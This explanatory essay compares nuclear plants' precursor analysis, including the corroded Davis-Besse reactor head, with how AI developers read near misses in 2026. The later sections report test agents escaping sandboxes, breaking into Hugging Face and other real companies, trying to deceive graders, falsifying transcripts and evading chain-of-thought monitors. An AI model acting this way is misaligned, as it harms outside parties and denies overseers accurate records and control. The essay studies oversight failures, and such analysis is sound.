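On October 5, 2024, operators at the first reactor of the South Texas Project tried to open a relief valve from the control room, and it did not move. The valve did the same job as the one at Davis-Besse, but here the danger was that it would stay shut when operators needed it to reduce the pressure. In *Final ASP Analysis*, Hunter (2025) gave the event a score of 3 in 1,000,000, which made it a precursor, though the score would have had to be 1,000 times higher to make it a significant one.

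No initiating event was involved, so the score depends on how long the valve was out of action, which the NRC counted as a year. If a test had revealed the fault after a month, the increase in risk would have been about one-twelfth as large, or 0.25 in 1,000,000, and the fault would not have counted as a precursor. Frequent testing therefore lowers the score even if it doesn't prevent the fault. This is reasonable, because the plant spends less time without the barrier.

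In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caught fire and burned for 41 minutes. The reactor tripped, and an emergency generator had to supply part of the plant's safety equipment. Analysts scored the event at 6 in 1,000,000, twice the figure for the South Texas valve, but it did not count as a precursor because Waterford's threshold for initiating events was 18 in 1,000,000. The number of precursors therefore depends partly on these thresholds, so people who compare counts should look at the scores too.

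### Recent counts and the rate of accidents

US plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, according to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). The first screening removed 141. Analysts examined the other 24 and found that nine were precursors, and an inspection finding at a plant that had filed no report added a tenth. Over the ten years to 2024 the program identified 74 precursors, the lowest total for any ten-year period since it began, and none was significant. In June 2026 the NRC published a notice that no event at a commercial plant in fiscal year 2025 had met the criteria for an "abnormal occurrence", a category that includes significant precursors (Federal Register, 2026).

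Hunter found no upward trend and took this as a sign that the plants' risk management and the NRC's oversight were working. The count only weakly supports this resilient reading. With an average of 7.4 precursors a year, chance alone will often move the annual total by two or three, so a moderate real increase could go unnoticed. The count also doesn't reflect severity. Two of the 74 events, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk that analysts assigned to the group. Hunter also reports that failures of emergency diesel generators produced 16 precursors in three years, matching the highest three-year total in the program's history. Such failures matter most during a loss of outside power, so the flat overall trend is not a good reason for a manager to dismiss this cluster.

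The scores can also improve an estimate of how often accidents happen, because they include near misses. Three Mile Island was one accident in the first 400 or so reactor-years of US operation, or about 2.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, an engineer looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that knocked out all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems. The NRC scores that near miss at 0.4, and it scores a 1978 power failure in the instruments at Rancho Seco in California at 0.3. Counting Three Mile Island as 1 and adding these scores gives 1.7 accidents, or about 4 per 1,000 reactor-years. The calculation is rough, but the program's first study also named these as the three major events behind its estimate.

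The list of significant precursors is the best statistical sign that US plants became safer. More than 30 date from the 1970s, 12 from the 1980s, three from the 1990s and one from the years since. The number fell from the 1970s to the 1980s even though more reactors were operating. Analysts have changed their models over time, which makes early scores less comparable with later ones, but a change in method alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall.

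Most of the plant models behind the scores leave out fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts have to estimate those risks separately. Plants do not usually have to report the failure of one of several identical backup systems, so analysts can miss two faults that overlapped. Analysts also have to decide which circumstances were luck. When a hurricane cut outside power to the St. Lucie plant in Florida in 1979, the reactor was already shut down, and analysts assumed a 75% chance that the event could have happened while it was running. The 1977 event at Davis-Besse scores 1 in 1,000, which looks low beside Dunn's "perhaps probable" for a reactor at full power. An analyst who treats the low power level as fixed will reach a much lower figure than one who considers what would have happened at a higher level.

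### The corroded reactor head

The one significant precursor since 2000 happened at Davis-Besse. During a refueling shutdown in early 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel found a cavity beside it. Boric acid in cooling water that leaked through the nozzle had eaten through about six inches of steel. The pressure was held back only by the stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, which was meant to resist corrosion and was not designed to hold pressure alone.

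Davis-Besse appears on the list of significant precursors seven times, more than any other reactor, but six of those events were between 1977 and 1985. By 2002 the plant had run for years without a serious event, and the NRC regarded it as a good performer. Greenpeace's *An American Chernobyl* (2006) counts eight reactors that since 1986 had near misses with a core damage risk above 1 in 1,000, and reports that only one had been on the NRC's "regulatory radar" beforehand. Greenpeace campaigns against nuclear power, and the NRC's current list has six such events for the same period. The finding is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all reactors the NRC was watching closely, because if it was one in eight, chance alone would produce the same result. Even so, a good rating clearly did not guarantee that a plant would avoid a serious near miss.

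Staff at Davis-Besse had seen signs of the leak for years. During earlier refueling shutdowns they found boric acid deposits on the lid and did not remove them all. They blamed leaking joints above it, a familiar problem they considered harmless, and believed dry acid on a hot surface would do little damage. When rust-colored particles began to clog the filters in the plant's air monitors, staff changed the filters more often. Each sign had an ordinary explanation, just as NASA's staff came to see foam strikes as a maintenance matter. In a later review, the company admitted that a focus on production had led the plant to accept degraded conditions.

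The industry had been warned about the hazard. Boric acid had corroded the reactor lid at another plant, Turkey Point in Florida, in the 1980s, and the NRC had asked all plants to watch for such corrosion. An NRC task force concluded in 2002 that the agency, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up adequately on such experience. INPO's information exchange had solved the problem of 1978, when nobody sent a warning, but people could still fail to see that a warning applied to them.

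The NRC also missed a chance to find the hole sooner. After inspectors found cracked nozzles at similar reactors in 2001, its staff drafted an order that would have shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year. The company objected, and the NRC agreed to let the plant run until February 16, 2002, six weeks before its planned refueling date. The lining held for those extra weeks, but treating that as proof that the compromise was sound would be outcome bias.

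The precursor program later scored the event at 6 in 1,000. The score covers the cavity and other faults that staff discovered around the same time, including an emergency drain that debris could have blocked. It shows how serious the situation had been, but it could not have served as a warning, because the program scores events only after plants report them. For years, staff saw the deposits as a cleaning problem, so they had no event to report.

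In November 2004 INPO published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, which describes how staff and managers should treat safety. Such principles may help, but outsiders have no good way to tell whether they changed how plants interpreted ambiguous signs.

### What field researchers saw inside the plants

John Carroll, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how nuclear and chemical plants review incidents. In work published in the 1990s, he distinguished between fixing a problem and learning from it. Engineers and managers usually want a cause they can correct. Once an investigation finds a faulty valve or a missed step in a procedure, they can correct it and close the file. Carroll called the appeal of such causes "root cause seduction". Finding one makes people feel that they have regained control, but they may never ask why the same kind of fault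 keeps appearing. The 1977 event fits his description, since replacing the missing relay would have repaired Davis-Besse without changing operators' instructions at any plant.

The anthropologist Constance Perin spent time in US plants and compared how different groups explained the same events. In *Shouldering Risks* (2005), she describes three ways of reasoning. Calculated logic relies on design limits and probabilities, real-time logic relies on the judgement of people dealing with a situation as it develops, and policy logic relies on budgets, schedules and regulation. She argued that the industry trusts calculated logic most, so a control-room operator's doubts may count for little beside an engineer's analysis. The precursor program uses calculated logic. Its scores let people compare very different events, but they leave out any worry that nobody has represented as a failure in the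 model.

Both researchers worked closely with a small number of plants, so their evidence shows how people reason but not how often that reasoning leads to mistakes. The NRC's records give their findings some independent support. Among the precursors linked to inspection findings that had a significant effect on risk, Hunter found that the most likely causes were inadequate procedures and ineffective corrective action programs, the systems plants use to record and fix problems. Plants evidently record many problems that they do not resolve.

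### The two industries side by side

| | US aviation | US nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Airlines must report accidents and certain serious incidents. Most near-miss reports are voluntary. | The plant's operator must report listed events. |
| Who receives reports | NASA, airlines' own programs, the FAA and the NTSB | The NRC, and separately INPO |
| Protection | Waiver of FAA penalties for many honest mistakes that people report in time | No general waiver for the company. Federal law bars retaliation against workers who raise safety concerns. |
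| Confidentiality | NASA removes names and identifying details | The NRC publishes reports that name the plant. INPO keeps its grades secret. |
| Volume | More than 10,000 reports a month to NASA | 165 event reports to the NRC in 2024 |
| How analysts score severity | No common probability score | Probability of core damage |
| Who may order a shutdown | The FAA can ground aircraft or airlines. NASA has no such power. | The NRC can shut a plant. INPO relies on pressure from other members. |
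| Where it failed | Dulles, 1974, and Reagan National, 2025 | Three Mile Island, 1979, and Davis-Besse, 2002 |

NASA receives roughly 700 times as many reports as the NRC, but the two counts are too different to show whether pilots are more open. An individual pilot can report her own mistake, while a nuclear event report comes from a company after a formal review. Plants also keep internal records of smaller problems, often thousands a year at a single site, which the NRC's figure excludes. A fair test of openness would compare those records with the airlines' internal programs.

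The best evidence is about how each industry decides which events matter. Over the ten years to 2024, 51% of nuclear precursors came from inspection findings, which require the NRC to identify a failing by the plant. Analysts found the rest through independent calculations, which they run even when nobody has done anything wrong. If the NRC had looked only for failings, as the FAA's reviewers mostly did at Reagan National, it could have missed up to half of its precursors.

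Such a score would be harder to build for aviation. A nuclear plant is a fixed installation with known equipment, and the core is the main thing to protect, so engineers can model most of the ways the core could be damaged. Conflicts between aircraft depend on weather, traffic and what two crews happen to see. Still, the FAA could calculate something simpler, such as the chance that two aircraft on a given pair of routes would collide if neither pilot saw the other. The FAA would plausibly have moved Route 4 sooner with such a figure, but nobody has tested this, and the tower's controllers had already explained the danger in words.

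Tamuz's study of reports to NASA offers some evidence that protecting people from penalties leads them to report. Nuclear plant workers have no outside body like NASA that offers a waiver for reporting errors. This is less of a problem than it seems, because equipment records and resident inspectors make a reactor trip hard to hide, but it matters more for errors that leave no trace.

It is plausible but unproven that INPO's peer pressure reduced significant precursors. Significant precursors became much rarer after INPO began its work, but over the same years the NRC tightened its rules, plants replaced equipment and improved training, and operators gained experience. Every US plant has had both INPO and the NRC since 1979, so there is no comparison group without INPO. Secrecy may encourage franker reviews, as Rees's account of a close community would suggest, but it may also protect a poorly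 performing plant from public pressure to improve. If INPO released old grades, researchers could examine this by comparing them with the precursors that followed.

Utilities also have a stronger commercial reason than airlines to correct one another. A crash at one airline harms its rivals somewhat, but passengers can switch to them, while people who lose confidence in one reactor tend to doubt them all. Davis-Besse still deteriorated, probably because its peers also believed the plant was running well.

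Regulators in both industries had the power to stop operations but did not always use it. The NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. In 2001, however, it drafted a shutdown order for Davis-Besse and did not issue it. Similarly, the FAA could have closed Route 4 but did not until after the collision. In the Davis-Besse and Route 4 cases, the regulator had a specific warning, but acting would have burdened a company or other users, and no accident had yet happened to justify it. A record of the shutdowns and route closures that regulators considered and rejected, including those where nothing went wrong afterwards, would show whether they usually judge such cases well.

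## How AI developers read their own close calls in 2026

On June 27, 2026, staff at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, decided to let a test continue after a security alarm, as the NRC had let Davis-Besse keep running in 2001. Two weeks later, AI systems in the same kind of test broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By the end of July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had found similar break-ins in its own records.

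Both companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a new model, both test how well it can hack. In these tests the model works as an agent, using software tools to carry out a long task by itself. It runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have no route to outside computers. The companies switch off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure the most the model can do. The sandbox is then the main barrier between an agent told to break into something and the internet.

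### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

OpenAI published a dated account in a technical report on August 26.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents used an improvised message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to test agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
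| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service, and responders found that agents had administrator-level control of it | They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| July 7–8 | Agents reached the internet again and started a new message board | They had resumed hacking tests on July 7 and did not notice |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | They did not notice |
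| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | They asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | They began stopping the tests, linked the activity to Hugging Face and told the company |

By late May, more than six weeks before the attack, OpenAI had a precursor, because agents had escaped the sandbox without doing serious damage outside it. The on-call staff in June had a plausible reason to be calm, since an agent in a hacking test is supposed to behave suspiciously, so an alarm can look like a nuisance. But they had already traced the alarm to a message board that no test called for. OpenAI reported what the staff advised but didn't give their reasons.

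The response on July 5 was the most thorough of the three, but it still failed. Staff found how agents had gained control of the service, closed that route and told the software's maker about the flaw. The tests resumed two days later, and within about a day agents had reached the internet again by another route. Nobody seems to have asked why agents kept looking for a way out, which resembles the "root cause seduction" that Carroll saw in nuclear plants. Colleagues had seen agents using the message board in May, but the leaders handling the July alarm did not know about it or what it meant. The warning had not reached them, just as a warning had failed to pass between Transocean's rigs.

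OpenAI learned of the rogue AI attack on Hugging Face about a week after it ended. Emily Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes the company's monitoring as inadequate and raises the possibility of a similar attack on a bank or hospital.

OpenAI admitted the missed warnings in two slightly different ways on the same day. In its technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should" have, which concedes a mistake by staff that "could" leaves open. It added that weaknesses in how it handled early signs had contributed to the incident.

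OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning, known as the chain of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favorable, because the company had improved its monitoring techniques by studying this incident. An alert would also have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test, which the June staff did not do.

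### "Warning shot" in words and in actions

OpenAI first called the attack an "unprecedented incident" in a statement reported by Fortune (2026) on July 24. Fortune also wrote that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about it the day before. OpenAI's own records already included sandbox escapes and unauthorized messages, though an attack by a group of agents on an outside company may well have been unprecedented.

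A few days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman was in Washington that week to press for a speedy rollout of the company's latest model. By August 26, OpenAI was itself using "warning shot" to mean evidence that capable agents can work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed, which is explicitly the vulnerable reading.

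OpenAI acted partly as if its safeguards had failed. It blocked the hacking test on July 20 and stopped all training and use of the main model involved on July 25. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI says the work caused significant cost and delay, which it would have had little reason to accept if it believed its safeguards had held.

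OpenAI now also requires staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the test continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop. The new rule instead requires a reason to continue, which is closer to what NASA's launch constraints were meant to do. Those constraints failed because a manager could waive them, so the value of OpenAI's rule depends on how freely staff declare alerts false.

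Some outsiders took the disclosure as marketing. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". A company does gain attention by describing its product's alarming hacking skill. But publicity cannot easily explain the halted training, and a company can have both motives.

A company is even less likely to delay a product just for publicity, because a delay gives rivals time to catch up. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was delaying the release of its Astra model in late August while it re-evaluated its safety practices.

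### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate each one. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase quickly took part, even though agents recognized in their reasoning that the activity was out of scope and unethical.

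The researchers found a narrow motive. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and these agents were trying to deceive the software that would grade their work. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked.

Wijk and colleagues also help explain why the attack ended. By the morning of July 12, many of the agents' runs had finished, including those of every central coordinator the researchers identified, and the break-in had produced little that helped with the scoring. Activity then fell sharply. OpenAI had not yet noticed anything, so the limited damage cannot be credited to its barriers.

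The researchers found that at least 20% of the agents in their data expressed interest in tampering with the transcripts of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators, but both use the same records, so tampering could also affect how companies learn of future close calls.

OpenAI set the scope of this work, which excluded the earlier incidents during training, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. The work covered only June 26 to July 13, with most attention on the last week. The outside researchers therefore confirmed much of what the agents did but did not examine what staff knew in May or why they let the test continue in June. Those questions matter most for understanding how OpenAI interpreted its near misses, and the only account of them comes from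 the company itself.

### Anthropic's first explanation

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its hacking tests and stopped all of them. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff examined 141,006 test runs and by July 24 had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment of an outside partner, Irregular, had left them connected.

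In one incident, four runs of the same test attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name and gained access to several hundred rows of its production data. In another, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real. The two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected anything.

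Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic later wrote that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. If that sample had been 1%, it would have had about a 6% chance of including even one of the six runs, which were serious enough that the review should have caught them.

In July the company judged the events to be "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. The harness is the software that connects a model to its task, and alignment is the match between a model's behaviour and what people intend. The company gave several reasons for "cautious optimism": its own proactive review had found the incidents, the models had used an open connection instead of breaking out, and the most recent of the three models had stopped once it recognized that its target was real.

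This reading largely took the incidents as signs of resilience, but its grounds were weak. The review was proactive towards the victims, but a rival's public embarrassment had prompted it. An open connection also means the sandbox, the main barrier, was missing and nobody had checked. Anthropic acknowledged that checks on internet access and live monitoring could have prevented the incidents. The third ground rested on a single run of one model.

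Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic in August and on September 2 called its reply "insufficient". He noted that the earliest known incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. He also complained that the company had not said whether the three incidents were the only ones, or whether anyone had seen unusual network traffic before July 23.

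### Anthropic's revised explanation

By August 31, Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment failures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026): the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and they had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic withdrew the July judgement in a later, longer assessment, writing that it should have avoided strong claims about Claude's beliefs that relied only on what Claude had written about them.

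The change came from experiments in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in an incident's record, altered the evidence it saw, and checked whether it acted differently. Mythos 5 had written many times that it was in a simulation, yet clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to its actions. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The older Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, was much less likely to continue attacking after researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

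When researchers replayed the run of the research model that had stopped by itself, the model continued the attack most of the time, and Anthropic concluded that the good ending "may have been a lucky outcome". In July the company had counted that ending as a sign of progress. It had mistaken luck for a barrier, and it found out only because it could replay the run. Airlines cannot send the same crew down the same approach a hundred times, but an AI developer can do nearly that if it keeps the model and the transcript. However, a model may behave differently in a reconstruction.

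Anthropic also discovered a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first review had used an automated search to select runs that might have had internet access, and the search missed some of them. Staff found the missing runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Casar had asked whether the first three incidents were the only ones. They were not, and the January incident had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

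The second search covered about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as the first, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is better reassurance than the first search gave, but finding four known incidents again is a weak test of whether the search would catch others. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also found that one type of monitor it had newly built would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

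The company still considers the incidents limited. It says that each involved one agent pursuing its assigned task, that the agents did not try to hide their actions, and that the incidents were more severe forms of known failures. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

### Eleven months without a filter

A different kind of close call concerned biological weapons. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones, to stop its models from helping people make such weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's disclosure in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models. Roughly 50,000 people had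 access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could have noticed the gap by reading the logs.

Anthropic then had one of its models check every message people had sent in that period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 exercise transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The company considered the gap very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

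Here the barrier was missing for eleven months and, as far as anyone can tell, no one took advantage. Someone looking only at outcomes would have seen no misuse and might have concluded that all was well. Anthropic instead wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely, an inference that Bayes' rule supports when a barrier has failed and circumstances have prevented harm. Its February report had not covered these platforms, and it raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

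### How far the responses went

Anthropic separately raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings, also from "very low" to "low", citing the recent disclosures about hacking tests. The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but changed the rating to reflect its uncertainty. Its unease therefore changed the official rating, whereas in the rover experiments only the feeling of risk had clearly changed.

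Anthropic also paused hacking tests by outside partners, and briefly its own, while it built several barriers where it had relied on one. Some of the riskier training environments stayed closed for several weeks. Most work had resumed by the end of August, but a few environments were still awaiting review. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* contrasted the pause with the company's earlier position that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules, and said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither is stopping". The article also listed the transfer of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but Anthropic says that effort began in April, before anyone knew of the incidents.

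The April effort shows the company could act on weak signals. In February it had rolled back three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty. Even then, human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use longer. Both responses concerned cheating in training, which Anthropic had watched for since an earlier model did it. Like the airlines in the 2016 study, Anthropic responded better to a familiar danger, and it says this work missed the tests, especially those of outside partners.

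Much less is public about other developers. Axios reports that Meta, like Anthropic, said in the weeks after the attack that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Google DeepMind supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but that doesn't show how Google interprets events in its own tests.

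### Near misses or incidents?

For the companies the agents broke into, these were not near misses. Agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. One of Anthropic's models deleted a real company's records. These events would probably count as AI incidents under the OECD's definition.

These events can still be near misses for something worse. The table shows what ended each one, as far as the investigations have established.

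| Event | What kept it from going further | Was that a barrier the developer had planned? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Runs ended, and the agents found little of use | No |
| Malicious package from Mythos 5 | The public software registry removed it automatically after about an hour | No, the registry's own safeguard worked |
| Break-in by Anthropic's research model | The model stopped, but in most replays it continued | Not a reliable one |
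| Attack by Claude Opus 4.7 | None of the four runs stopped because the target was real | No |
| Missing biological classifiers | Apparently nobody tried to misuse the models | No |

Most accounts do not describe any of these cases as close to catastrophe. The agents' aims were narrow, and neither company found evidence of a model pursuing power for its own sake. Some safety researchers disagree about the attack on Hugging Face. They point to the number of agents that cooperated and the attempts to alter records, and worry that a more careful group could hide inside a developer's systems and bring later models under its influence. That argument depends on abilities and motives that the agents in July did not show, so it is more a forecast of a future event than an assessment of this one.

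The events of late May and June fit the usual definition of a near miss better. Agents had left the sandbox and could have caused real harm, but little had occurred yet. OpenAI's staff could see these near misses, and they were the ones the company could have learned from while the harm was still small.

### An unrealistic test, or a sign of what is coming

Both developers have argued that the setting was unusual. OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The versions customers use also have safeguards that the tests lacked. OpenAI found that adding its production instructions and software to the same test could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where people are not asking the model to carry out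 a cyberattack.

The argument is sound about customers but less convincing about rarity. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (about 22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, so impossible or nearly impossible tasks were common. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent. Agents had built message boards before the July attack, and built another soon after staff cleared the old one. OpenAI says that improvised communication was rare during training, but only one agent has to start a board. If one agent in 10,000 would do so, a test with 20,000 agents would have an 86% chance of producing at least one board, and OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents.

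The objection also does not change the fact that the barrier failed. If an engineer cuts the power to test a backup generator and the generator does not start, it is not reassuring that the outage was staged. OpenAI's sandbox was meant to contain agents that were trying to break into things, and it failed to contain them.

Other evidence suggests a wider problem. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, and that such probing increased during one of the runs that produced the main model. In August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test. The test gave it access deliberately, so a misconfigured connection cannot explain that case. When Anthropic recreated elements of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and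 two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The drop is encouraging, but 30% is not rare, and Anthropic is unsure how well such simulations predict real behaviour. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

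If similar behaviour had been visible before, why did this event become a warning when the earlier ones did not? The essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* starts from the claim that little about the hack was new. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, complains that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. Experiments on near misses partly explain the timing, because visible damage makes people more likely to read an event as a sign of vulnerability. The late-May sightings had no victim who could announce a break-in.

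### What outsiders could check by November

METR's later work shows how much a review depends on access. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

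METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said the models might plausibly have already crossed an early-warning threshold. A more extensive study of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed on November 5. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help rivals go faster and so increase the risks. He may be right, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement as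 well as Anthropic's.

One further incident remains fully redacted. Anthropic asked an instance of Mythos 5 to check a draft of the August Risk Report against internal records. The Next Web reports that the model criticized the redaction and rated the incident among the most informative about alignment. A company's own model is a poor substitute for an independent auditor, but Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair.

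There are too few cases to estimate how often AI developers misread their close calls. OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to describe, and it is unclear whether the law required them to disclose it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that European reporting duties may not cover an unreleased model. Their openness also makes them look worse than companies that have published less. Anthropic has urged other developers to search their own transcripts. Until those developers publish what they searched and how, outsiders won't be able to tell whether a developer with no reported close calls searched carefully or didn't search at all.

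## What AI developers would need in order to learn from near misses

A frontier developer that finds a near miss in its records usually has no legal duty to tell anyone. Three US states have passed laws that make frontier developers report a "critical safety incident". California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three laws define the term identically. Going by the New York text that Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes, it covers four kinds of event:

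- someone steals a model's weights (the files that hold what it has learned), and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model contributes to a catastrophe, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

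Only the deception category can include a near miss, because the others require actual harm. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July when OpenAI had published only a summary, doubted that even the attack on Hugging Face would qualify. The agents had tried to pass a test with stolen information, which may count as deceiving OpenAI, but they may just have used every means available. Another condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. The risk of catastrophe was the hardest condition to establish, because a break-in with limited damage is far less serious than mass injury.

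The August findings strengthen the case for deception, since the outside researchers concluded that the agents were trying to fool the software that graded them. The findings are much weaker evidence of a higher risk of catastrophe. California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI governance think tank. The escapes OpenAI's staff saw in late May did no known damage outside the company, so they would fall even further below the threshold. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer must know how serious an event was before it has to report, although the purpose of reporting is to find out.

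Developers have 15 days to file a report in California and 72 hours in New York. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, a developer in New York must also warn the police or another competent authority within 24 hours, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Fines in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

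The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines by type of harm: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A breach can qualify without anyone being injured, so the European categories fit the attack on Hugging Face better than the American ones. OpenAI notified the EU authorities. But GovAI notes that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with one another.

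### New federal definitions in October 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website after a practice copy of the form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a defense official in charge of designing the process. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that press accounts did not specify how the government would check compliance or what sanctions it could impose.

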